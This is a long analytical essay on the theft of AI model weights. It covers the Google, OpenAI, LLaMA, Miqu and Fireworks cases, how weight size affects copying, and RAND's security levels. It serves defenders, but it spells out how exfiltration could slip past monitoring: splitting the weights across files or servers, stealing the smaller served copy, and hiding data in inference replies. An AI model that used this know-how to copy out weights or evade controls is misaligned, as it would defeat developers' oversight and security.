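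The Google and OpenAI files don't quite fit the study's definition of insights. Ding's documents were largely about chips, and the researchers treat computing power as a separate ingredient of AI. OpenAI's files described a consumer product. Like insights, though, the files were hard to guard because employees needed them for ordinary work and a reader could use some of them without having the rest. In these respects they were more like a customer list or a lidar drawing than model weights. They were also small: two thousand pages of plain text take up about six megabytes, and even with diagrams Ding's collection would probably have fitted on the cheapest USB stick on sale.

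He didn't need a USB drive, because a personal cloud account let him take the files without carrying anything out of the building. The employee who returned to Apple allegedly used personal accounts as well. This fits Cyberhaven's logs, which contain more incidents involving personal cloud storage than removable media.

AI tools may spread know-how further inside a company. Security staff at leading AI developers told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code could reveal restricted information to an employee who has no permission to see it. Desjardins had a similar problem when staff put confidential records in a folder that the thief could open, but a coding assistant could reveal information by answering a question, without anyone making a copy.

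Protecting a model's weights does not protect the knowledge behind them, but the study notes that access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create them. It therefore treats protection of the weights as a starting point for protecting insights, although it says a company might reasonably guard its weights more strictly than its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

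### Whether thefts of weights have gone unnoticed

In the three cases at Google and OpenAI, nobody is accused of taking weights, and the published accounts don't mention a USB drive. One explanation is that far more employees can open a design document than can copy a model. Another is that these people had little use for weights. Ding wanted to sell a system for running AI chips, and he could not have learned how to build it from a copy of Gemini. According to the indictment, his job gave him access to confidential information about both the AI models and the machines, and the trade secrets he took were about the machines. That is weak evidence that he chose what suited his business, because someone allowed to read about a model may still be unable to copy its weights.

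A third explanation is that insiders have taken weights and nobody has noticed or disclosed it. Three cases are too few to rule this out. If one in three insider thefts at AI companies involved weights, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance (two-thirds cubed) that three cases picked at random would include none. The three cases are also a biased sample, because in each one somebody noticed, identified a suspect and went to court.

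Ding's case shows that even a disorganized theft can go unnoticed for months. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took 19 months to find the first uploads, and it looked for them only after Ding had publicly presented himself as the head of a competing business. A careful thief working for an intelligence service would not pitch to investors, so the company would not have that reason to look.

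Cases also stay out of public view because of secrecy and slow legal proceedings. The public learned of the charges against Ding in March 2024, 22 months after his first upload. On the same timetable, an insider who copied weights in spring 2025 would face public charges in early 2027. Prosecutors can also ask a court to seal a case, and Alfozan's was sealed briefly. A company that discovers a theft may prefer not to sue, especially if the thief has gone abroad and a lawsuit would mainly reveal its security failure to customers and investors.

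The theft of weights may be noticed sooner than the theft of documents. Ding's uploads were small enough to look like ordinary work, while copying a large model moves far more data and is easier for automatic alerts to detect. Publishing stolen weights would also reveal the theft, which is how several leaks by outside recipients became known. Thefts that stay hidden are therefore most likely those where the thief evaded monitoring and the buyer kept the model private.

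The lack of court cases over stolen weights is poor evidence that insiders have left weights alone, because nobody knows what share of such thefts become public. If half do, the chance that three thefts would all stay hidden is about 12 per cent, but if only one in ten does, the chance is 73 per cent. The known cases are better evidence about the employees whom companies catch. These employees tend to take documents that their jobs already let them read and send them to their own accounts.

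AI companies could supply better evidence by reporting how many attempts to copy weights their systems have blocked or flagged. They have a reason to be reluctant, because an attacker whose attempt was missing from the count would learn that nobody had noticed it.

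## Model weights that leaked, and what could be done afterwards

The known court cases involve documents, but model weights have also leaked. RAND wrote in 2024 that there had been at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral that became known as Miqu. In both cases the developer had given copies to people outside the company, and one of those copies apparently became public.

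### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. According to CyberScoop, Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported that somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access.

The person used the name "llamanon" and shared versions of the model with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, these take up about 14 and 130 gigabytes. Both are smaller than the lowest estimate of the CIA archive's size. Press reports don't establish whether llamanon was an approved researcher or got the files from one.

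Llamanon shared the files as a torrent, so everyone who downloads them can also send pieces to other people. A torrent has no central server to shut down, and the files stay available as long as somebody keeps sharing them. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, supposedly to help the company "save bandwidth". By 4 March, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, one user had the smallest version running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which was less than the 24 gigabytes on the best gaming cards of the time.

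A takedown request can remove a file or a link from one website, but it doesn't remove the copies on thousands of private computers. Meta had more influence over people who wanted to obey the law. Stanford researchers trained a version of LLaMA to follow instructions, then withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

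The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". His prediction is hard to check because Meta could not see what people did with their copies, and a scam email written by LLaMA looks much like one written by any other model.

### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user named Miqu Dev uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Someone posted a link on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, users soon noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and scored close to GPT-4 on one test. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat the strongest model Mistral had published in most early tests.

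Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer that had received it early. Mistral's checks on its own staff would not have helped, since this person worked for the customer. Mensch's wording suggests the employee wanted to share the model rather than sell it.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight with fewer bits to save space. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The copy carried a watermark, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer.

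Mistral does not seem to have tried to have the files removed. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article. By then another user had converted the weights back to a larger format and posted the result, so removing the original upload would no longer have taken the weights offline.

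### Later cases, up to November 2026

In early October 2026, criminals used internal credentials to break into Fireworks AI, a US company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers. For a small number of customers, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to a company notice quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incomplete models were unfinished weights, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. In a second breach on 24 October, an intruder reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

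Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group that steals for money, so an insider probably wasn't responsible. The weights also may not have been the target. 杨 writes that the attackers wanted to resell access tokens, the digital keys that let a program use a model. Google's investigators have seen such thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Tokens are easier to sell than weights because the buyer doesn't need any hardware to run the model.

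In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through one of its suppliers. It had given the model to only about 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. The report concerned people using the model, not copying its weights, and Anthropic can cut off that kind of access by closing accounts.

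An upload to Hugging Face in November 2026 is much more doubtful. An anonymous user, burner22, claimed in *numbat* to be releasing an unfinished Anthropic model of about 7.7 terabytes. The page listed one of the model's 772 files, or about 0.1 per cent of it. As evidence, burner22 pointed out that the name "numbat" appears in previously leaked Anthropic source code, and that the numbers in the files are consistent with one another. Anyone who had read that code could have chosen the name, and a short program can fill a file with random numbers in the right format. Anthropic could find out by comparing the file with its own copies, but outsiders can't. Hugging Face nevertheless counted 5,846 downloads in a month.

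In the three confirmed cases, the weights came from a copy that the developer had given to a researcher, a customer or a hosting company. A developer that guards its own servers well can still lose a model this way. The cases are weaker evidence about the risk from employees of leading developers, because Meta and Mistral had chosen to let outsiders hold the files, and a company that never does so avoids this kind of leak.

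### What a thief still needs

A thief needs the model's architecture as well as its weights, but this was no obstacle in the 2023 and 2024 leaks, because Meta had published code for LLaMA and Mistral had built Miqu on Llama 2, whose architecture was public. The newest closed models have secret architectures, but RAND considers an architecture harder to protect than weights. It takes up far less space, more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. A thief may also be able to infer it from how the weights are arranged, although Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this doesn't always work completely. An insider who can copy the weights probably already knows the architecture.

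Hardware is a bigger problem for a person acting alone. One gaming card could run the smallest LLaMA, but a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for the model's working data. The chips also have to exchange data quickly. A thief could rent them, but the rental company would have a record of a customer running an unusually large model.

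### What a thief escapes

The developer can't monitor how someone uses a private copy of the model, cut off their access by closing an account, or tighten the copy's safeguards when someone finds a way around them.

People commonly remove the safeguards built into the weights of models that anyone can download. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety restrictions removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The number shows how easy removal has become, but it doesn't measure how many people use such models to do harm, and many of the 6,500 are probably variants of the same few originals. Hugging Face took down one model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up.

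A stolen copy doesn't get the developer's later improvements, and the thief has to rebuild any search tools or other software that the developer had connected to the model.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

The Fireworks breaches exposed several kinds of data, and what a company can do afterwards differs for each. Fireworks revoked the stolen credentials, which made them useless, and warned the affected customers. One of them, the software company Notion, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it kept there. Despite these steps, anyone who has a copy of a customer's unfinished model can keep using it, even if the customer later trains a better version.

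Some of the harm from stolen customer records can be reduced afterwards. After the Korean thefts, people replaced their bank cards. Victims of the Desjardins theft could not easily replace their social insurance numbers, but a bank that knows about a theft can check loan applicants' identities more carefully. The owner of stolen designs can sometimes get a court to restrict their use. Once model weights are on the internet, the developer doesn't know who has them, and changing the model on its own servers doesn't change the copies.

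The developer can still make some uses of a stolen model less effective. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer could use its own copy, and more computing power than most thieves have, to find those flaws first and tell the software's makers. Anthropic did something similar before any theft, when it gave Mythos Preview to the 40 or so companies it had chosen so that they could strengthen their security ahead of a wider release. This approach depends on the developer learning of the theft early and on people installing the fixes. It also works only for dangers that somebody can fix, so a model that helps with fraud or weapons would remain just as useful to a criminal.

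### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

Some people argue that the theft of a model matters less than it seems because better ones soon replace it. The two leaks of 2023 and 2024 support this argument. In July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a better model, for almost anyone to use. Miqu was about four months old when it leaked. Mensch called it "an old model" and hinted that Mistral had already made something better. Neither company seems to have lost much business.

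The saving from a theft would also shrink quickly if the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months. GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. At that rate, a competitor could match it for $39 million after eight months and for less than $10 million after two years, even if chips became no cheaper. These figures apply only to a competitor that already has the data, chips and engineers to train such a model. Stolen weights would save anyone else much more than the price of the computing.

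Nevo is right that a dangerous model can still do harm after its developer has released a better one. But the extra danger from a particular theft can fade if somebody publishes an equally capable model, because criminals then no longer need the stolen one. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models", according to Stokel-Walker. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks he was warning about, so he has a financial interest in raising concern. If he is right, though, open-weight models would soon match a stolen model of ordinary abilities.

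If a stolen model is unusually good at something dangerous, it could remain the only such model without safeguards for years, because other developers may decide not to publish anything comparable. How long it stays especially dangerous depends much more on what outsiders can get elsewhere than on the developer's own next release. A developer therefore has reason to keep protecting a model after it stops selling it, or to delete the copies it no longer needs. Retired weights in a forgotten backup could still harm people even if they had little value to the developer, as was true of the millions of inactive files at Desjardins.

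### Copies held by the public, a rival or a state

When someone posts weights openly, the developer and everyone else find out quickly. The people who gain most are those who could not have stolen or trained a model themselves, including small-time criminals, students and security researchers. *Runaway LLaMA* argued that earlier open models had done much more good than harm, and expected the same of wider access to LLaMA. That was a reasonable judgment about the models of 2023, but it doesn't necessarily apply to far more capable ones. Publication also prevents the thief from selling the weights, so a thief who wants money has a reason to keep the copy private.

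A rival company would mainly want stolen weights to save time and money, so it would gain less from them as better models appear. It would also risk a lawsuit like the one Waymo brought. Distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers, may be safer. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation captures only part of what a model can do, and it requires many questions, which the developer may notice and block. A rival with the weights could ask as many questions as it liked in private. Better defences against distillation could therefore make stolen weights more attractive to rivals.

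A state can afford the hardware to run stolen weights and can ignore foreign courts. It also has good reason to keep the theft secret, because publishing the weights would alert the developer and give the model to the state's own enemies. If the developer did not discover the theft, it could not warn anyone. The state could use the model for hacking or intelligence work, and could study the weights to find ways round the safeguards on the version the developer still sells. The copy would fall behind the latest models, but it would remain useful for hacking as long as it could beat a target's defences.

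A private copy can also become public later. A rival or an intelligence agency would have to let its own engineers and administrators use the stolen weights, and any of them could copy the files again. The original developer would have no say in how carefully the new holder chose or supervised these staff.

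## How large the weights are, and whether they fit on a drive

Customer lists and engineering drawings fit easily on a USB drive, so their size did not protect them from theft. Model weights are much larger. Whether their size helps defenders, as RAND expected, depends more on where the thief copies them from than on the number of bytes.

### Calculating the size of a model

A model's size depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits the developer uses to store each one, known as the precision.

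size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly train a model at 16 bits per weight and run the finished version at 8 or 4, which saves memory and usually reduces quality only slightly.

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral published the weights of a model this large in October 2026, along with a quantised version that runs on four Nvidia B200 chips. Four B200s have less than 800 gigabytes of memory in total, so the quantised version must be smaller than the 1 terabyte needed at 8 bits.

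The leading closed laboratories do not publish the file sizes of their models, but RAND suggests using open models to estimate how much storage a given number of parameters needs. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 754 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to the blogger Willison's *GLM-5.1* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis lists its precision as 16 bits, or two bytes per parameter, and multiplying that by the number of parameters gives almost exactly the published size.

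The formula's estimate is a little low for Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot, released in July 2026. The model's description, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format, which should come to 1.4 terabytes. A copy of the published files on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 terabytes, about 11 per cent more. Part of the difference comes from the format, which adds an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights. That raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at a higher precision.

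DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also larger than the formula predicts. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 865 gigabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, but at 4 bits per weight it would take up only 800. SemiAnalysis lists a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights, which explains the excess. For a model stored mostly at 4 bits, adding about a tenth to the formula's answer gives a good estimate.

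RAND also expected leading models to grow substantially, but among these open models, file size varies much less than the number of parameters. Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.1 but takes up only 3 per cent more space, because it uses a quarter as many bits for most of its weights. A better model need not be larger. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, takes up the same 1.51 terabytes as GLM-5.1. Closed models could be several times larger than these, but a company can't assume that its models will outgrow portable drives.

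### What portable drives can hold

Cisco's 2008 *Data Leakage Worldwide White Paper* warned of new 64-gigabyte devices "the size of a pack of gum" that could hold the contents of an entire hard drive. A third of the IT professionals in Cisco's survey named USB devices as their top concern about data leaks, ahead of email at 25 per cent. One of those 64-gigabyte devices could have held the 9.7 gigabytes that Levandowski took from Waymo six times over, but storing Kimi K3's weights would have taken 25 of them.

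It would now fit on one portable solid-state drive (SSD), which stores data on chips instead of spinning discs. StorageReview, a website that tests storage products, recommends the Crucial X10, whose largest version holds 8 terabytes, enough for five copies of Kimi K3. Another drive on the site's list, the Lexar ES5, weighs 49 grams. Its 2-terabyte version cost $199.99 when the site reviewed it and could hold any one of the Chinese models described above.

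Drives have become faster as well as larger. StorageReview measured the Crucial X10 writing about 1,800 megabytes a second, and some newer drives reach 3,000 or more (Murphy, 2026, *These are the 5 best external SSDs of 2026 we've tested*). Portable hard disks, which use spinning discs, are so much slower than SSDs that the British consumer organisation Which? warns readers not to compare its speed ratings for the two kinds.

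The table gives copying times for a model with one trillion parameters. A good SSD can easily reach the faster speed, and the slower one is typical of a portable hard disk.

| Precision | Size | Time at 1,000 MB per second | Time at 100 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 TB | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours |

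Copying often takes longer in practice. Many SSDs slow down during a long transfer once their fastest memory is full, and an old USB port can limit the speed of a new drive. The data also can't reach the drive faster than it reaches the computer. If the weights come over an ordinary office network at 125 megabytes a second, a terabyte takes more than two hours.

Gekker and colleagues' claim that an insider could take years of research "in minutes" is therefore plausible for weights, but only for the last step, copying them to the drive. Copying them that quickly requires a fast drive, a modern port and a complete copy of the weights already on the machine or on something connected to it at high speed.

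### Whether a model is a single file

A large model can be split across many files. Kimi K3 consists of 118. Its weights are in 96 numbered pieces, most of them about 17 gigabytes, and the rest are small files such as code and documentation. Every fourth piece is slightly smaller than its neighbors. The model has 93 layers, the successive stages that process its input, and about one layer in four has a different design, so each piece probably holds roughly one layer.

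An alert triggered only by a single enormous file would miss a model stored in pieces like this. Each piece is less than twice the size of Levandowski's whole download, and an engineer who works with video or large datasets might move a file that big for ordinary reasons. A company has to add up how much data each person moves over weeks as well as hours.

Splitting the weights can also help the defender, because the model needs all its pieces to run as intended. The Desjardins employee, by contrast, could have stopped after any month and still had names to sell. If a company has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing each piece that somebody copies, the chance that all 96 pieces get out unnoticed is 0.99^96, or about 38 per cent. If the company has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each piece, the chance that they all get out unnoticed falls below 1 per cent. The defender loses this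 advantage if the thief can copy all the pieces to a drive in one session, because the company then has only one chance to notice.

Part of a model may still be useful to a thief. Kimi K3, like many large models, is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and use only 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4 per cent, are active for any one token. A thief couldn't take just that 4 per cent, because different tokens need different experts. But a copy with a few experts missing might still answer many questions well, while a copy with half its layers missing would probably produce nonsense until somebody retrained it.

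*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. That is reasonable for a lone thief who wants a working model. It is less safe for a rival laboratory or a state, which could study the part for clues to how the developer built the model and might have the chips to repair a damaged copy. Kimi K3's main settings file, which describes the model's architecture, is only 7 kilobytes and would fit on a few printed pages.

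A developer also has several versions of a model to protect. Z.ai published GLM-5.1 at 16 bits and again at 8 bits, and the chipmaker NVIDIA made its own quantised version of Kimi K3. Mistral kept training Large 4 for three weeks after first showing it to customers, which raised its score on a coding test from 28 to 41 per cent. Someone who stole the earlier version would have had a weaker but working model.

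Closed developers probably have similar collections, with snapshots from different stages of training, a high-precision copy for research and smaller copies for serving customers. A thief would need to move only the smallest version that was good enough. If a company's original is 2 terabytes and the version its customers use is half a terabyte, alerts based on the original's size would have a threshold four times too high to catch the theft of the smaller version.

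### Sending weights over a network

Size protects weights best when the thief has to send them out through a connection that the company watches. *Aggressive Compression* considers an attacker who has broken into a server that answers customers and has to hide the stolen data among the model's ordinary replies. The paper gives the chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance that the company notices the theft on any given day and T is the number of days it takes. If p is 1 per cent, a one-day theft succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a 200-day theft about 13 per cent.

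The paper acknowledges that a fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, but the formula shows why defenders try to make T as large as possible. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do so in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A separate, trusted computer checks whether the model would have produced the server's replies, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide very little data in each reply. In their example, a server sends about a terabyte of replies a day, and the check increases the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200.

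Rinberg and colleagues tested their check on models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, so its performance on larger models is less certain. Their broader point doesn't depend on the exact figure. A network theft that moves a lot of data quickly is easier to detect, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model no longer worth having. A long enough delay could make the theft pointless for a competitor, who gains less from stolen weights as better models appear, but it would do less to stop someone who wanted a dangerous ability that no published model had.

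Between these extremes, the attacker can steal from many servers at once. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that would be 100 megabytes per server. A company therefore needs to add up the data leaving all its servers, just as it needs to add up the pieces that one employee copies.

### What a portable drive changes

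The speed of the outside network doesn't limit how fast an insider can copy data to a portable drive. At the speed StorageReview measured for the Crucial X10, copying a terabyte takes a little over nine minutes, about 1/31,000 of 200 days. *Aggressive Compression* excludes insiders who can copy the weights to a drive.

In the paper's formula, T would be a small fraction of a day for such an insider, so the usual defence would do little. Even a company with an excellent chance of noticing a theft within a month would probably be too late. It would have to notice the copying during those minutes or prevent it altogether. A person standing next to the right machine can therefore easily copy a model that a much more skilled hacker on another continent would find hard to steal.

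The main finding of Brown and colleagues' paper is that an attacker could make stolen weights at least ten times smaller than standard practice would suggest, if the attacker could afford to restore the model's abilities afterwards. This makes size an even weaker defence. The researchers' main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their measurements suggest that larger models may shrink even more easily, but they did not run a full test on a leading model.

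For an insider who can already copy the weights to an 8-terabyte drive, a smaller copy saves only a little time. The smaller size helps more earlier in the theft, because moving less data attracts less attention. A 1-terabyte model shrunk to a tenth of its size would be 100 gigabytes, still about ten times what Levandowski downloaded. Shrunk to a hundredth, which the paper also considers achievable, it would be about the size of his download. A company that sets its alerts according to the full size of its weights could therefore miss the theft of a smaller copy.

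Brown and colleagues also propose marking the weights so that a developer can trace a stolen copy. They judge this to be cheap and reasonably hard to defeat. A mark could help in a dispute with a rival or after a public leak, but it doesn't prevent copying. The developer also has to obtain the stolen weights to check them for the mark, which may never be possible if a state keeps its copy on its own servers.

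### Where size helps the defender

The size of model weights hinders an insider with a USB drive mainly during staging, when the thief moves data to a place where it can be copied out. The Desjardins employee did this when he moved files from a shared drive to his work computer. Someone stealing weights from an office would similarly have to move them from a server to a machine with a usable port.

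Copying a terabyte onto a work computer before moving it to a drive is awkward. Many work laptops have a terabyte of storage or less, much of it already in use, and the transfer would take hours over an office network. A researcher who normally uses a model by sending it text and reading the replies might receive a few gigabytes of data on a busy day. A transfer hundreds of times larger would be obvious to anyone measuring traffic, and the company would have time to act before the data reached a drive.

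Benesse's subsidiary had an alert for unusually large transfers, but the alert did not cover the customer database, so the engineer's copying never triggered it. Model weights would trigger such an alert more easily than customer records do, but only if the alert covered the servers that hold the weights.

Size is a much poorer signal of theft inside a data centre, where large transfers are part of normal work. A company has to load the weights each time it starts another group of servers to run a model, and a training run regularly saves new copies in case something fails. An alert for every transfer above a terabyte would go off so often that staff would soon ignore it. The destination is a better signal than the amount. A terabyte moving between two servers that run the same model is routine, but a tenth of that going to a machine that has never held weights deserves an immediate look.

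An insider who can plug a drive into a server that holds readable weights doesn't need to stage them on another machine first. Few people should be able to do this, because data centre technicians may not have permission to read the weights, and researchers who do may never enter the building. If someone has both kinds of access, the defender has only the time it takes to copy the weights to stop them, which could be a few minutes or several hours depending on their size.

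## Safeguards that would stop a USB drive from reaching the weights

An insider at the right machine may need only minutes to copy the weights, so a company has to keep insiders from reaching any machine that has both the weights and a usable USB port. RAND's 2024 study describes how to do this at five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

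RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks, not a formal standard. They rest largely on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Keeping weights on servers

At SL1, a company keeps most copies of the weights in a cloud provider's data centre and trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company devices. An employee could still have a copy of the weights on a laptop with a working USB port.

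At SL2, every copy of the weights has to stay on a server with built-in encryption and access control, and nobody may save the weights as an ordinary file on an ordinary disk. RAND recognises that researchers may make extra copies for their own work, so the company must either block these copies or regularly search its network for them. Desjardins had no such check when its marketing staff copied customer records to a shared drive.

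A company at SL2 also records every use of the weights in a log that nobody can edit, which would help it identify a thief afterwards. But RAND does not count insiders among the attackers that SL2 should stop, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The whole development team may have access to the weights, and a team member could break the rules by copying them to another machine.

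### Using weights without reading them

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. Its central rule is that nobody, however trusted, can read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them. Employees instead work through software that lets them use the weights for a particular purpose. RAND describes three ways to arrange this, and a company can use different ones for different jobs.

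The most restrictive option is to let employees use the model only through a small set of functions that the security team has checked. An employee who just needs answers from the model can send it text and receive text. A researcher who wants to train the model further can send data through it, see the results from its last layer and send back corrections, without seeing the weights. The checking has to be thorough. RAND warns that someone could collect all the weights by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless function that returns one at a time.

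Researchers often need to run their own code, and a security team could not check all of it in advance. RAND proposes letting them run it on a protected server that accepts code and data freely but sends back very little. For example, a researcher could use the server to average a billion weights and receive only the result.

For work that needs unlimited access to the weights, RAND suggests an isolated room. The computers there have no network connection and no working USB ports or Bluetooth, and security staff stop people from carrying electronic devices in or out. Researchers can read every weight but can take away only what they remember or write down. A 250-gigabyte copy at 4 bits per weight contains 500 billion weights, which would fill about 167 million pages at one character per weight and 3,000 characters per page. RAND's main concern is that hidden devices may become harder to detect.

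RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access. Up to 100 people could run their own code with limited output, up to 50 could use the isolated room and up to 20 could make full copies. If these groups did not overlap, 170 people would have some special access. If each person is 98 per cent likely to be honest, as in Nevo's example, the chance that all 170 are honest is about 3 per cent. A cap is therefore not enough by itself, and it helps much more when most of the people it covers cannot take the weights away.

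### USB ports at SL3

At SL3, the company enforces its security rules in software wherever it can, instead of relying on employees to follow instructions. One of RAND's examples is disabling USB ports for any device the company has not approved. A written rule alone failed to prevent data theft at Desjardins, as did incomplete blocking software at Benesse.

Even device-control software that works perfectly still lets insiders copy files to approved drives. It cannot replace keeping model weights off office computers. For weights, it is best used as a second barrier in case a copy reaches one of those computers anyway.

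SL3 also requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public area to the machines. Staff must search frequently for intruders (for example, every hour) and routinely for unauthorised devices (for example, every month). A monthly search could find a drive left in a server, but would probably miss one that a technician plugged in for 20 minutes.

### How much an output limit lets out

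RAND illustrates an output limit with several figures that do not fit together well. It equates one limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, with about 100 bits a second, but the correct figure is about 890 bits a second (400,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds). The mistake makes little practical difference, because even at the higher rate only 3.5 gigabytes could leave in a year and a terabyte would take about 285 years, however fast the insider's USB drive was.

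RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, which is about three and a half times what the hourly limit allows. It advises companies to assume that a thief would take a 4-bit copy, even if the original is stored at higher precision. A 1-terabyte model stored at 16 bits would then count as 250 gigabytes. One researcher would need 250 months, or about 21 years, to take that much, while fifty researchers working together would need five months.

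Together, the same fifty researchers could take out 600 gigabytes a year. RAND's example of a suitable total limit is less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, or less than 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. To stay within that limit, each researcher could take out only about 17 megabytes a month, roughly a sixtieth of the suggested quota.

RAND also recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole. The table shows how long a theft from a 1-terabyte model would take at 1 gigabyte per person per month. The smallest copy is a hundred times smaller than the full model, a reduction that Brown and colleagues consider achievable.

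| Size of the stolen copy | One researcher | 50 researchers together |
|---|---|---|
| 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months |
| 100 GB | 8 years | 2 months |
| 10 GB | 10 months | Less than a month |

A conspiracy of fifty researchers is very unlikely. In Nevo's example, the expected number of dishonest people among fifty is one, so the middle column is the better guide to the risk from insiders. But an outside hacker who took over many accounts could use their quotas without recruiting anyone. A company therefore needs a limit on the total for all accounts as well as on each person, and both should be much stricter than 1 gigabyte a month if the model can be shrunk to a hundredth of its size.

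The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought companies could introduce them without much disruption to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The amount of disruption probably depends on the job. A researcher who needs a few charts a day would hardly notice a limit of 17 megabytes a month, but someone who has to examine millions of the model's internal signals would soon reach it.

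### Removing the ports and banning the drives

At SL4, the company adds physical safeguards to the software that protects the weights. Staff remove the machines' USB ports or fill them with epoxy, and take out cameras, speakers and wireless parts that could transmit data. Nobody may bring a laptop, phone or USB stick into or near the protected area. Even two people acting together cannot reach the machines without further approval.

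These physical measures are especially useful against administrators. An administrator like Schulte can restore his own rights on a server, but he can't restore a port that has been filled with epoxy. Someone could still remove a storage drive from a server without using a port. Encryption protects against this, and RAND recommends it from SL1 onwards. At SL2, the keys are kept in a separate management system, so a stolen drive would be unreadable on its own.

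SL4 also extends the output limit to every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and requires hardware to enforce it, such as cables that can carry only a little data. RAND's example is a yearly total of 5 per cent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. This limit would be hard to meet while running a busy public service. A server sending a terabyte of replies a day, as in Rinberg and colleagues' example, would use up the year's allowance in a little over an hour. RAND says that the right threshold needs more research. A company might do better to apply Rinberg and colleagues' check to the replies and limit only the data that fails it.

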